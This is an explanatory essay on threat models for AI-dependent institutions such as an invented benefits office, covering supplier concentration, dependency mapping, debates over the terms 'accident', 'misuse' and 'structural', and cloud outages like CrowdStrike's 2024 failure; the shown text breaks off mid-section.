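# Structural failure in AI-dependent institutions: building threat models without an attacker or a misaligned AI

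## What structural failure is and how to recognise it

Structural failure is harm to institutions that arises from how their suppliers, incentives and systems fit together, without any person or AI intending it. A hospital, bank or government department that relies on AI may have to stop work because a data centre loses power, a supplier triples its prices, or a company its staff have never heard of goes bankrupt. None of these events requires an attacker, and the AI may have worked just as its makers intended until the service stopped. The subject lies between AI safety, which has mostly studied hostile users and AI systems with the wrong goals, and older research on bank runs and industrial disasters, which deals with collapses that nobody wanted.

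Preparing for such failures requires a threat model, a structured account of what could go wrong for a system, how it would happen, how likely it is and how bad it would be. In computer security, analysts usually start from an attacker and ask what that attacker wants and can do. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from advanced AI, starts from the same place in its threat modelling for misuse. It considers what an AI model can do, what kinds of "threat actors" might use it and what they would do with it, then describes the most plausible pathways to harm and the damage to expect from each.

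A threat model without an attacker has the same parts as one with an attacker, but the writer has to start somewhere else. A workable starting point is whatever many institutions share. The writer then asks what ordinary event could remove or spoil it, how the loss would reach people, and what those people could fall back on.

### A benefits office and the chain behind it

The example here is an invented benefits office that receives 2,000 claims each working day. AI software reads the forms and evidence, compares them with the rules and drafts a decision. One of 60 caseworkers then approves or corrects the draft. Working by hand, a caseworker can finish ten claims a day, so all 60 can finish 600, or 30% of the daily intake. If the AI stopped, the backlog would grow by 1,400 claims a day, or 7,000 in a five-day week.

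That makes the office an AI-dependent institution, meaning an organisation that could not do its essential work at the required volume if its AI services stopped. Its staff could still decide some claims during an outage, so it has some manual fallback (the ability to do essential work with people when AI is unavailable), but far too little to meet the required volume. An office that used AI only to tidy the wording of its letters would not be AI-dependent, however much it spent on the service.

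The caseworker opens a claim in an application, a program that the office buys from a software firm. The application sends the text of the claim and a set of instructions over the internet to a provider, a company that runs a foundation model and sells access to it. A foundation model is a large general-purpose AI model on which developers build many different applications. The provider's computers check whether the account's key is valid and whether the account has gone over its limit, then pass the request to a machine that holds a copy of the model. The provider may own that machine or rent it from a cloud company, which rents out computing power. The machine stands in a data centre, a building that supplies electricity, cooling and network lines to many thousands of such machines. The model writes the draft decision, which travels back along the same route, usually within seconds.

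A stop at any point in the chain leaves the caseworker with the same blank screen. The service can stop even when all the equipment works, because the software firm has failed to pay the provider or the provider has retired the model. The office typically has a contract only with the software firm, so it has no standing to ask the provider or the cloud company for anything.

Concentration is the degree to which many institutions rely on few suppliers at some layer of this chain, and it can be hard to see. An office may keep a second application from a rival firm for failover, which means moving work to a backup supplier when the main one fails, and then discover that both firms send their requests to the same provider. If that provider fails, both applications fail. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one shared cause disables several components, including backups that looked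 separate. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) describes the same exposure for whole economies. One model can support hundreds of applications, so a single fault disrupts all of them at once. A fault can also be a skew in a leading model's answers, which then appears in hiring, lending and content moderation together. This condition is known as monoculture, in which many decision-makers use the same or similar models and so make the same mistakes.

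Hacker and colleagues write about systemic risk, a term from finance for the risk that a whole sector, rather than one firm, stops performing its function. It is easily confused with structural failure, but "systemic" describes how far a failure reaches and "structural" describes how it comes about. A structural failure can be small, such as one office losing its only supplier, and an enemy can cause a systemic one.

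### Why catastrophe analyses look for an adversary

Most published analyses of AI catastrophe start with a hostile human or AI. Shah and colleagues make this unusually explicit. They sort the pathways to harm into four areas by what drives them. In misuse, "the user is an adversary"; in misalignment, where a system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, "the AI is an adversary". Mistakes happen because the real world is complex, and structural risks come from factors such as incentives and culture. They then set mistakes and structural risks aside and devote the rest of the paper to misuse and misalignment.

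They argue that ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and staged release, already makes severe harm from honest mistakes very unlikely and should work about as well on AI's mistakes. They also argue that structural risks tend to need a separate remedy each, often a new norm or institution, which an AI developer is badly placed to supply. This is a fair account of what one company can do, but it offers the benefits office very little help. The argument about mistakes concerns harmful outputs, while the office's problem is a good model that stops producing outputs. The paper's examples of structural risk include AI companions, misinformation and a gradual loss of human control, but none is a supplier failure.

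California's legislators drew a similar boundary in *California SB 53* (2025), a law for developers of the largest models. It defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists the scenarios as help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, and escape from the developer's control. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* describes the law as covering firms whose models could be catastrophic "if misused or misaligned". A long halt in benefit payments could plausibly cause deaths and large financial losses, but it would match none of those scenarios. The definition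 also requires the model to contribute materially to the harm, which an offline model does not do.

One prominent review now gives the topic less attention than it did. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which governments initiated after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, had a section on market concentration and single points of failure. It warned that finance, healthcare and other critical sectors could all be vulnerable at once if one widely used model had a fault, and added that there was little research on predicting or mitigating such failures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) has no counterpart to that section. It narrowed the scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, which leaves out failures such as a power cut at a data centre, and its chapter on systemic risks covers labour markets and human autonomy.

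Part of the explanation may be that risks involving a villain come to mind first. In *What we're missing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Justin argues that misuse and misalignment are among the first risks anyone would think of, and compares them to the Victorian worry that Britain would run out of coal. That worry was sensible, but it did not account for climate change, which came from the coal people kept burning.

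The neglect is also easier to defend for AI agents than for outages, price rises and bankruptcies, which need no agents and were familiar to purchasing departments long before AI. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 software tools that AI agents can call on, accepts that structural risks may arise when agents replace human operators on a large scale, but finds them "mostly theoretical" so far. That may have been right about agents in March 2026.

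Information security has had categories for all of this for years. The Software Engineering Institute (2010), a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, divided operational cyber risks into the actions of people, failures of technology, failed internal processes and external events. Deliberate action is one subclass of the actions of people. External events include legal issues, business issues and dependence on outside services, which cover most of the benefits office's troubles. Readers from that field may know the word "structural" in a different sense. In the US government's guide to risk assessment, according to Rolling Thunder Security's *NIST SP 800-30 Rev. 1*, a "structural" threat source is a failure of equipment, environmental controls or software. The meaning used in the literature on AI goes back to a short article from 2019.

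### Misuse, accident and structure

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, observed that analysts were dividing AI risks into misuse and accident. Misuse covers people using the technology unethically, for instance to make deepfakes or turn a drone into a flying bomb. Accident covers systems behaving in ways nobody intended, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road and hits something. Both categories concern the last link in the causal chain, so they invite remedies aimed at that link, either deterring the user or improving the engineer.

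On this account, they miss how a technology changes the situation in which people act. The article's main illustration is the European railway system before the First World War. Interlocking timetables meant that a country had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent reading of the war's origins, this pushed governments that were largely acting in defence into a far bigger conflict than they wanted. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered. But the trains ran as designed and nobody misused them, so neither "misuse" nor "accident" describes whatever the railways contributed to the war.

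Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe how AI can alter the structure around it and how that structure can alter what people do with AI. For example, if better sensors and data analysis let one nuclear power find another's hidden missiles, the exposed power has a reason to strike early in a crisis, and a war could follow in which no AI system fires anything. The influence ran the other way in early 2018, when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Commentators blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive car would look bad beside its competitors. A new chief executive was reportedly thinking of closing the unit at the time.

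The article's central idea is a counterfactual. The misuse and accident perspectives each pick out one agent whose different behaviour would have made the harm much less likely. A structural perspective starts from situations in which the risk would stay about the same even if one agent behaved differently. The article compares this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than which skier set it off. Shah and colleagues, including Dafoe, later turned this idea into a definition. Structural risks are harms that arise from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems, and that changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented. The definition also requires the cause to build up slowly enough to leave time, in principle, to counteract it. A sudden outage can meet that condition,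 because its cause built up over the years in which every office in the country bought from the same supplier.

Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, splits structural risk into three classes according to what comes first.

- Antecedent structural causes begin in society. The custom among programmers of publishing their work openly is one of Kilian's examples: it could lead a state to build a freely available model into its defences without knowing of a critical flaw in it.
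- Antecedent AI system causes begin in the technology. Kilian points to the algorithms that choose what people see on social media, which many hold partly responsible for political polarisation, and to the same threat to nuclear deterrence that Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe.
- Deleterious feedback loops run in a circle. Companies hurry their systems to market to keep ahead of one another, governments invest so as not to fall behind rival states, and each kind of haste feeds the other.

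All three classes can occur in the benefits office. If the finance ministry makes every office take the lowest bid and they all end up with the same software, the cause is structural and came before the AI. If the model becomes good enough for the office to stop replacing caseworkers who leave, the change started with the technology. The feedback loop sets in once the staff has fallen from 60 to 40 and can process only 400 claims a day by hand, down from 600. Fewer people then remember how to decide a claim unaided, new recruits have nobody to learn from, and giving the AI even more of the work looks like the only sensible option.

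Kilian admits that the sorting is "somewhat of a chicken-and-egg problem", since every interaction sets off others. The classes are more useful as prompts for a threat model than as strict categories. They also cover more than structural failure as defined here. Several of Kilian's examples end with someone using an AI system to design a weapon or spread propaganda, so a person is directly responsible for the harm.

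### What critics say about the category

Krueger (2023) attacked the older two-way division in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers. The objection also raises a problem for the newer division. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) had used "accident" for unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from machine-learning systems, for example when their designers give them the wrong objective. Krueger accepts that this was a useful simplification at the time, but argues that the two-way division has no good name for the most likely case, in which developers know that their product may hurt outsiders, would rather it did not, and release it anyway because they gain by it. "A known side-effect is not an accident", Krueger wrote in the comments, and "misuse" is also wrong because almost nobody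 wants the disaster.

Some readers replied that people blame one another for accidents all the time. Steven Byrnes gave the example of a driver who shuts his eyes for twenty seconds on a dare and accidentally drives through the front door of a shop. John Wentworth said that industrial accidents usually come from a painfully obvious risk that nobody mitigated. Much of this disagreement is about connotations, and Krueger later conceded part of it, clarifying that the main objection is to using the two words as a dichotomy. But the underlying point still holds, and it applies fully to commercial shocks, because a provider that doubles its prices knows that some customers will not cope.

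Criminal lawyers recognise several degrees of fault between intent and accident. A comment under another forum post on structural risk lists them as oblique intent (a known side effect), recklessness (a known chance of a side effect) and negligence (a chance the person should have known about). Most of what goes wrong between an institution and its suppliers probably falls into these three categories.

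Rohin Shah, the lead author of the DeepMind paper, raised a different worry in reply to Krueger. Shah thinks that calling a product failure an "accident" invites blame, since people call the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX accidents and still blame Boeing. "Structural" suggests that the fault lay in the structure and that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. This worry applies to Justin's definition of structural risks as those in which an accumulation of events leads to harm "such that no individual actor or action can be specifically blamed". A provider's lawyers could use that definition to argue that the provider was not at fault.

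Krueger called this a good point but answered that "accident" is also misleading, because it lets people think that developers only need to be more careful, when incentives will keep pushing them to be less careful. Both views can be true of the Boeing 737 MAX. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) uses it, along with the space shuttle *Challenger* and the reactor at Three Mile Island, as a case in which structural mechanisms inside an organisation came before the disaster. Boeing's managers are still responsible even if we can explain why they drifted, and if anything the explanation shows where pressure has to be applied. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, the pattern is what economists call moral hazard: the actors whom the experts judged most responsible for dealing with AI risks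 can leave others to bear the consequences, and so have structural reasons not to act. Regulation, liability and compulsory insurance are meant to change those reasons, and all three depend on someone being answerable.

The remaining objection, and the most damaging to structural failure as a category, is that everything has structural causes. Burglars respond to incentives, and so do engineers who skip a test. Sam Clarke and Whittlestone, in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, therefore treat structure as a perspective one can take on any risk. On their view, it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural, but one can ask how much structural causes matter to a given risk, or how much changing incentives would reduce it. Clarke went further in a later comment, arguing that when something goes wrong, the reason can be bad intent, incompetence or incentives, often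 in a complicated mixture, and that sorting cases by which of these they "mostly" are adds little except confusion.

The boundary of structural failure will always be somewhat blurred, so a figure for the proportion of structural failures among all AI incidents would mean very little. But somebody writing a threat model has to decide what to do about a particular danger, and a rough sorting is useful for that if each group calls for different safeguards. Shah and colleagues defend their four areas on this ground. They say outright that the areas overlap and leave gaps, and that they grouped the risks by the remedies that work. Clarke and Whittlestone also allow for defining a class of risks in which structural causes are especially important, as long as the definition says so and accepts a blurred edge.

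### A test with three questions

The debate produced a test that readers can apply to any scenario. It is similar to the classification in *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), which groups large-scale risks from AI by whose actions lead to the harm, whether those actors are unified and whether they act deliberately.

**Did anyone aim at this harm?** "Anyone" includes an AI system, and "this harm" means the one the threat model describes, which for the benefits office is late or missing payments. A person may deliberately sign a contract or close a product without aiming at that harm. Motives are hard to read from outside, as published work on AI shows. *The AI risk repository* (2024) is a database of risks that researchers collected from earlier documents. Of its entries on centralised power and unfairly shared benefits, 35% present the risk as intentional and 33% as unintentional, while nearly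 all the rest are unclear or don't state the intent.

**Would replacing the people involved have prevented the harm?** This test imagines an ordinary, competent stranger in each post, with the same budget, information and orders. If the harm goes away, the problem was staffing or training. If only someone with exceptional virtue or foresight would have acted differently, the cause lies in the posts themselves.

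**Did each decision look reasonable to whoever made it?** Of all the questions, this one helps least in identifying the type of failure, but it helps most in keeping the analysis honest. A yes does not clear anyone of blame, since the engineers who switched off Uber's brake presumably had reasons that satisfied them. Beside each answer, the writer should record what the person knew at the time, so that readers can tell an unlucky decision from a reckless one.

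For structural failure, the answers are no, no and yes. Many real events are less clear-cut, usually because a trigger of one kind sets off damage of another. It helps to ask the questions separately about the trigger and about how the harm spread. In all four cases below, the benefits office ends up unable to pay claimants on time.

| Case | Did anyone aim at the late payments? | Would other people in the same posts have prevented them? | Did each decision look reasonable to its maker? | Result |
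|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty software update at the provider | No | The fault, perhaps; the spread, no | Usually | Mixed: accident and structure |
| Price rise that the office cannot afford | No | Probably not | Yes | Structural, with a known side effect |
| Government order that removes a model | No | Probably not | Yes | Structural, with a deliberate trigger |
| Attack on a provider that many offices share | Yes | The attack, perhaps; the spread, no | For the offices, yes | Mixed: misuse and structure |

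For the provider, the faulty update is an accident. A more careful engineer might have caught the error, but the next one, made by someone else, would have stopped the same offices at the same time because they all depended on one service. Analysts who classify the event only as human error will recommend better testing at a company the office does not control. To find a measure the office can take itself, they also need to consider why so many offices stopped at once.

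How to classify the price rise, and how to respond to it, depends largely on why the provider raised the price. If the provider's own costs went up, any management in its place would pass them on, and an office with a fixed budget could then afford fewer drafts. Nobody wanted claimants to wait, but the provider could have guessed that some would, which puts its decision at the level of oblique intent or recklessness. The provider may instead have raised the price because it knew its customers faced a high switching cost, which is the money, time and quality lost in moving from one supplier to another. The late payments are still a side effect in that case, but the provider is exploiting the offices deliberately, and competition law may help more than a backup supplier.

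When a government orders a model's removal, officials act deliberately, perhaps because they think the model is dangerous, and they may be right. The order is not about the claimants. Another official with the same law and evidence would probably sign it too. An institution can lose a model this way while all the machines involved are working, so the provider's record of technical reliability does not show how likely this is. Withdrawals happen, as users of Anthropic's Fable 5 found in June 2026.

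If an attacker picks a provider because so many offices depend on it, the case fails the test at the first question and is by definition not a structural failure. Yet nearly all of the harm comes from the structure, since the same attack on a supplier with one customer would hurt only that customer. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that many real risks combine several causal pathways or resist classification, and Shah and colleagues advise giving a mixed case the safeguards that belong to each of its parts. For the office, these safeguards overlap a good deal, because caseworkers who can decide claims by hand are useful whatever caused the outage. A backup supplier is a less certain safeguard because an attacker who has studied the office, unlike a power cut, might target the backup too.

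## Mapping what an institution depends on

A backup supplier is useful only if it keeps working when the main one stops. To check this, the benefits office needs a dependency map, a record of the suppliers behind each essential task, including those the office has never dealt with.

Suppose the office has merged with its neighbours into a regional service, simplified its forms and allowed the AI to decide routine claims without a caseworker. It now handles 10,000 claims a day. The AI decides 8,000 of them at $0.50 each, for a total of $4,000. The other 2,000 go to 100 caseworkers, who cost $250 a day each, for a total of $25,000. With the simpler forms, each caseworker decides 20 claims a day, so a claim decided by hand costs $12.50, 25 times as much as one decided by the AI. If the AI stopped, the office would need another 400 caseworkers to keep the backlog from growing by 8,000 claims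 a day.

### From the task to the power supply

The manager drawing the map starts with the tasks that the office must finish for people to get their money: taking in claims, checking evidence, deciding, paying and hearing appeals. A list of software tends to leave out AI built into other products, such as a document scanner or a telephone system, though it is an easier place to start. For each task, the manager estimates how much the office would still get done without AI, which for decisions is 2,000 claims out of 10,000. The manager can leave out a service that only tidies letters.

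Each remaining service depends on a chain of suppliers: the application vendor, the provider, the cloud company, the data centre, the chips and the power. For each link, the manager writes down who the supplier is, how the office knows this, and how long the service would last if that supplier disappeared. The last entry is there because some losses take effect much faster than others. A data centre that loses both its mains supply and its own backup power shuts down within minutes. If the company that designs its chips closed, the chips already installed would keep working, and the provider would run short of replacements over the following months.

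Suppose the office is thinking of buying a second service as a backup for deciding claims. Its map might look like this.

| Link | Current service | Proposed backup | Where the office can find out | If the link disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application vendor | Firm A | Firm B | Its own contracts | Service stops, perhaps after a few days |
| Provider | Provider 1 | Provider 2 | The vendors' lists of subcontractors | Service stops at once |
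| Cloud | Clouds X and Y | Cloud Y | The providers' public documentation | Service slows or stops |
| Data centre | Several, including one leased site | Several, including the same site | Company filings, news reports | Service slows, or stops if the others are full |
| Chips | Mostly Nvidia | Mostly Nvidia | Company filings | Shortages over months |
| Power | Unknown | Unknown | The data centre's owner | That site stops within minutes |

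Both services use Cloud Y and the same leased site, so the backup is not independent. A buyer who read only the first two rows would miss this. The office should treat an unknown entry as shared until someone learns otherwise.

Power is the hardest row to fill in. Data centres used to buy nearly all their electricity from utilities, but many developers now plan their own power stations. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) puts the planned gas-fired capacity of these stations at 177 gigawatts. A site with its own gas turbines depends less on the public grid but more on the gas supply, so two sites with no power line in common may still rely on the same pipeline.

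The largest public map of the whole industry is *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* by Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026). The researchers started from 36 developers of foundation models and searched month by month for news articles, press releases and company blogs published since November 2022. They used a language model to extract relationships between organisations from more than 13,000 documents. After cleaning, the network has 4,520 organisations. The researchers ranked the better-connected ones by their position in the supply chain. TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, was at the top, and US federal agencies were close to the bottom, where organisations depend on many others and supply few. A government benefits office would be in a similar position.

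### Why the map stops at the first contract

Most institutions can fill in little beyond the first row. The office has a contract with a software firm, which may prefer not to name its provider because a customer who knew the name could buy from the provider directly. Withholding the name also leaves the firm free to switch to a cheaper one.

Even a cooperative vendor may have no fixed answer about what its service depends on. One entry in the data of Cen and colleagues describes IBM as renting models from OpenAI when its clients' applications need a larger one, so only some of a client's requests might reach OpenAI. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), a report on the company's prospectus for investors, describes software that Anthropic, the provider of the Claude models, has for moving work between several clouds and four families of chips. Consecutive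 claims may therefore be handled in different data centres.

Public records fill only some of the gaps. Cen and colleagues checked 50 randomly chosen relationships by hand and confirmed 45 in every detail. For four of the other five, they could not check the source, in some cases because the page was gone. The links in their data are therefore mostly sound. But about 80% of the relationships rest on a single document in a given month, and private deals leave no public document, so finding no link between two suppliers in such a dataset is weak evidence that they are independent.

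Several things can take the office further:

- Data-protection law often helps. In the European Union, a firm that processes personal data for a client needs the client's authorisation before it brings in another processor, so vendors keep lists of these subcontractors. The provider and the cloud company usually appear on them. The chipmaker and the power company do not, because they never touch the data.
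- The office can refuse to sign until the vendor names its provider and clouds and promises notice before changing them. At $4,000 a day the office spends about $1 million over 250 working days, which gives it some weight with a software firm and almost none with a provider.
- Staff can log every interruption and compare the times with the providers' public status pages. If two services repeatedly stop within minutes of each other, they probably share something, whether or not anyone will say what.

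### Measuring concentration among providers

If every benefits office in the country drew such a map, many of the maps would contain the same names. The usual measure of this is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared market shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

With shares in per cent, a monopoly scores 100² = 10,000 and ten equal firms score 10 × 10² = 1,000. Dividing the index by 10,000 gives the probability that two randomly picked dollars of spending went to the same supplier.

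The newest shares come from Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a venture capital firm's report on business spending. It gives Anthropic 55% of what businesses spend on access to models through a programming interface, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%. The index is 55² + 31² + 9² = 4,067, and the missing 5% can add at most 25, if it all went to one firm. Two dollars of this spending picked at random have about a 41% chance of having gone to the same provider, roughly the same as in a market of two and a half equal firms. The previous year's shares were 40%, 27% and 21%, which give an index of between 2,770 and about 2,910, so by this measure concentration rose steeply.

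These figures call for caution because Menlo Ventures is an investor in Anthropic, the company it ranks first, and its page congratulates Anthropic on its flotation. The report draws on a survey of nearly 400 decision-makers at American companies, according to 岳 (2026) in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, so it provides little evidence about public bodies or other countries. An earlier survey by a16z, another venture capital firm, put OpenAI first with about 56% of spending. That survey sampled 100 chief information officers at very large companies, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality*. The index is fairly robust to a dispute over who leads because it uses only the size of each firm's share, so a firm with 56% contributes 3,136 points by itself, whichever firm it is.

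It is much less robust to a change in how market share is defined. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, used shares of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models, and calculated an index of only about 1,150. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of prices, reports that the index fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026. It labels the latest figure "moderately concentrated", which fits an older US threshold of 2,500 for high concentration. The 2023 US merger guidelines lowered that threshold to 1,800.

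Much of the gap between 1,150 and 4,067 probably arises because one figure is based on usage and the other on spending. Menlo Ventures finds that open-source models, which anyone can download and run, account for 19% of usage but only 4% of spending, because they are so cheap. Developers who use OpenRouter have also chosen a service that makes switching easy, so they are likely to spread their work more widely than most. The spending figure, allowing for the investor's bias, is the better guide for the benefits office, which buys a finished application and cannot switch at will. Providers may also be more concentrated than average for the office's kind of work. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists legal and health-related tasks among those in which a few commercial providers dominate, and a disability claim involves both.

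The office can apply the same formula to its own work. All 8,000 automated claims go through one provider, so its index is 10,000, however competitive the market is. Splitting the claims equally between two providers would lower the index to 50² + 50² = 5,000. But if both providers ran those claims in the same building, the index at the data-centre layer would still be 10,000.

### Rivals with the same landlord

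The shared building has a real counterpart. In May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would use all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, with more than 300 megawatts of power. SpaceX owns the site, and its xAI business develops Grok, a competitor to Anthropic's Claude. In June, Constantin (2026) reported in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* that the rent was $1.25 billion a month. SpaceX had struggled to use the site for Grok because of delays in the connection to two other campuses more than ten miles away, an ageing network and a mixture of chip generations.

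Anthropic's contract with SpaceX covers capacity at two sites, Colossus 1 and Colossus II, though news reports often attribute the whole rent to the first. Willison (2026) quotes the relevant passage from SpaceX's filing. SpaceX was training Grok 5 at Colossus II at the time. The rent has since grown. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared the two companies' filings and found that by October Anthropic had agreed to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December. The total could reach $120.5 billion by 2029. After fixed periods that end in January and March 2027, either company may cancel on 90 days' notice. An office that relies on Claude therefore indirectly depends on a contract with this clause, even if it has never dealt with either company.

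Google, like Anthropic, has agreed to rent computing power from SpaceX. It will pay $920 million a month from October 2026 for about 110,000 Nvidia chips, according to 董 in *合计700亿美元！SpaceX先后与Anthropic和谷歌签下大单*. The index of 4,067 counts Anthropic and Google as independent firms. If SpaceX could stop both, they would behave like a single firm with 64% of the market, and the index would rise to 64² + 31² = 5,057. That is an upper limit, because each gets most of its computing power elsewhere and the reported terms don't place them in the same building.

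Cloud providers overlap in the same way. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists Anthropic's spending commitments from a draft of its prospectus, including $111 billion with Google Cloud, $110 billion with Amazon and $31 billion with Microsoft. OpenAI also distributes its models through Google Cloud, according to an entry in Cen and colleagues' data. An office that uses Claude and keeps an OpenAI model as its backup could therefore have both running on Google's machines. Anthropic warns investors, as Forlini reports, that Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with it and could "prioritize their own compute needs". All three are also Anthropic's shareholders and customers.

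Losing a landlord would not necessarily stop Claude, because Anthropic could move work to its other suppliers, but it would leave Anthropic with less capacity. Anthropic doubled some customers' usage limits when the Colossus deal began, so the most likely effect of losing that site is tighter limits. The office would then have some requests refused at busy hours, and its backlog would grow by a few hundred or a few thousand claims a day instead of 8,000. A map can show where rival services could fail together, but estimating how often they do requires outage records, such as those of 3 September 2026.

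### How many institutions are exposed

Shared suppliers matter more as more institutions depend on them. Bengio and colleagues reported in early 2026 that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week. In some countries more than half the population used them, while the share was probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Their report doesn't cover single points of failure, and some of the more direct statements about reliance on a few models now come from the insurance industry. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report by insurers and researchers, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) put more than 80% of deployments on three providers. They advise insurers to exclude losses from the failure of such a provider for now, because too many customers could claim at once. An office that counts on its insurance to pay for an outage should check the policy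 for that exclusion.

Use of AI is close to universal among larger companies. a16z cites a panel of about 1,000 medium-sized and large businesses in which around 85% used OpenAI and about 55% used Anthropic, so many must have used both. Menlo Ventures estimates that yearly business spending on AI rose from $33 billion to $177 billion in the twelve months to September 2026. That is growth of about 15% a month. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, found a rise of only 1.65% in October among American customers of Ramp, an expense-management company. The two populations differ and a single month is weak evidence, but the slower growth is a reason not to assume last year's pace will hold when projecting exposure.

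How deeply companies rely on the services is harder to establish. One clue is the share of work done by software agents, which keep running when no employee is watching. Menlo Ventures reports that agents account for 80% of the text that models process on OpenRouter. Another clue is whether companies that use a provider's tools for building agents have made those tools their main platform. In *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, Marshall (2026) reports that 52 of 75 companies with OpenAI's tools had done so, compared with 17 of 45 with Anthropic's. Among the 162 companies that named a main platform, 33% named OpenAI, 24% Google and 11% Anthropic, a very different order from the ranking by spending.

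These surveys count customers and dollars, not how many institutions depend on AI. The benefits office spends only $4,000 a day but would lose 80% of its decisions without AI. Nobody appears to have asked a large sample of institutions how much essential work they could still do without AI, which is what each office is asked in the first step of the map.

### Why buyers choose the same few suppliers

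The concentration has ordinary economic causes. Training a foundation model is expensive, but serving another customer costs comparatively little, so a provider with many customers can charge each of them a smaller part of the training cost. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* found this pattern in prices, where a model that cost 10% more to train sold for only about 4% more. Computing power is a second barrier. By Forlini's account, Anthropic has committed to spending between $542 billion and $567 billion on it, and few newcomers could sign such contracts.

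Buyers also want the best model. Deedy Das, a partner at Menlo Ventures whom 岳 quotes, says that the most capable models get the great majority of business spending because they are so hard to build, though no company's lead is permanent. A change of leader does little for resilience if most buyers switch to the new one together.

Large suppliers have advantages for an institution that is worried about outages. A provider with many thousands of customers can afford security specialists and engineers on duty all night, which the benefits office could not. It can also repair a fault for all its customers at once. Anthropic says its software for moving work between clouds took years of investment, and a small provider with one data centre would have nowhere to move the work.

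An office that switches away from the provider most others use may therefore have more interruptions. Suppose the large provider stops for two working days a year and a small one for four. The office would delay 16,000 automated claims a year with the large provider and 32,000 with the small one, so on its own figures it should choose the large one. If 50 offices reason the same way, they all stop on the same two days, and none can lend caseworkers to another. Each office has made a sensible choice for itself and has no reason to consider the effect on the other 49, but a finance ministry that pays for all 50 does have a reason to.

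## Learning from cloud outages that had no attacker

Large cloud outages have already stopped thousands of organisations on the same day, much as the failure of a shared provider would stop the 50 benefits offices. AI services run on the same clouds, and cloud operators have documented their outages in more detail than most AI providers have.

The main evidence comes from post-incident reports, in which operators describe what failed and when. The writers have logs that outsiders don't, but they work for a company that may face lawsuits and that largely decides which failures to write up. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, promises a public report only for issues with "broad and significant customer impact" that also meet a technical condition, such as a total power failure. Published reports therefore cover large outages much better than typical ones.

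### Bad data sent everywhere at once

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs in the core of Windows, where it can watch every other program. Besides updating the software, the company often sends out small data files that describe new kinds of attack. It released one of these files to customers' Windows machines at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The file called for 21 input values but the software supplied only 20, a mismatch that The Hacker News (2024) calls the most prominent of several shortcomings. When the software looked for the missing value, it read past the end of its list into unrelated memory. An ordinary program would have closed, but a fault in the core of Windows crashes the whole computer.

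CrowdStrike's automatic checker also assumed 21 values, so it passed the file. Earlier files of this type had accepted anything in the 21st place, so the program had never needed to read that value. SecurityWeek lists the lack of a specific test among the causes. CrowdStrike released new versions of its program in stages but sent the data files to everyone at once.

The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then more than 8 million machines were restarting repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. This did not help most of them, because a machine that crashed while starting up could not download the correction. Somebody usually had to start each one in a restricted mode and delete the file by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis*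 (2024) reports that about 99% of installations of the affected type were back online by 29 July, ten days after the release.

In the benefits office, a failure like this would also remove the manual fallback. The 100 caseworkers need computers to decide their 2,000 claims, so the office would lose all 10,000 decisions a day even if its AI service still worked.

Google's outage of 12 June 2025 began in Service Control, a program that checks whether each request to Google's cloud has permission and is within the customer's quota. On 29 May engineers had added a new quota check, which they released region by region. The faulty code ran only when a certain kind of policy arrived. None did, so the code "was never exercised during this rollout", according to Google's report, which the ticketing company Ventrata reproduced for its customers. A gradual release catches only the faults that appear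 during it. The engineers had also left out a feature flag, a switch that turns new code on for a few users or regions first.

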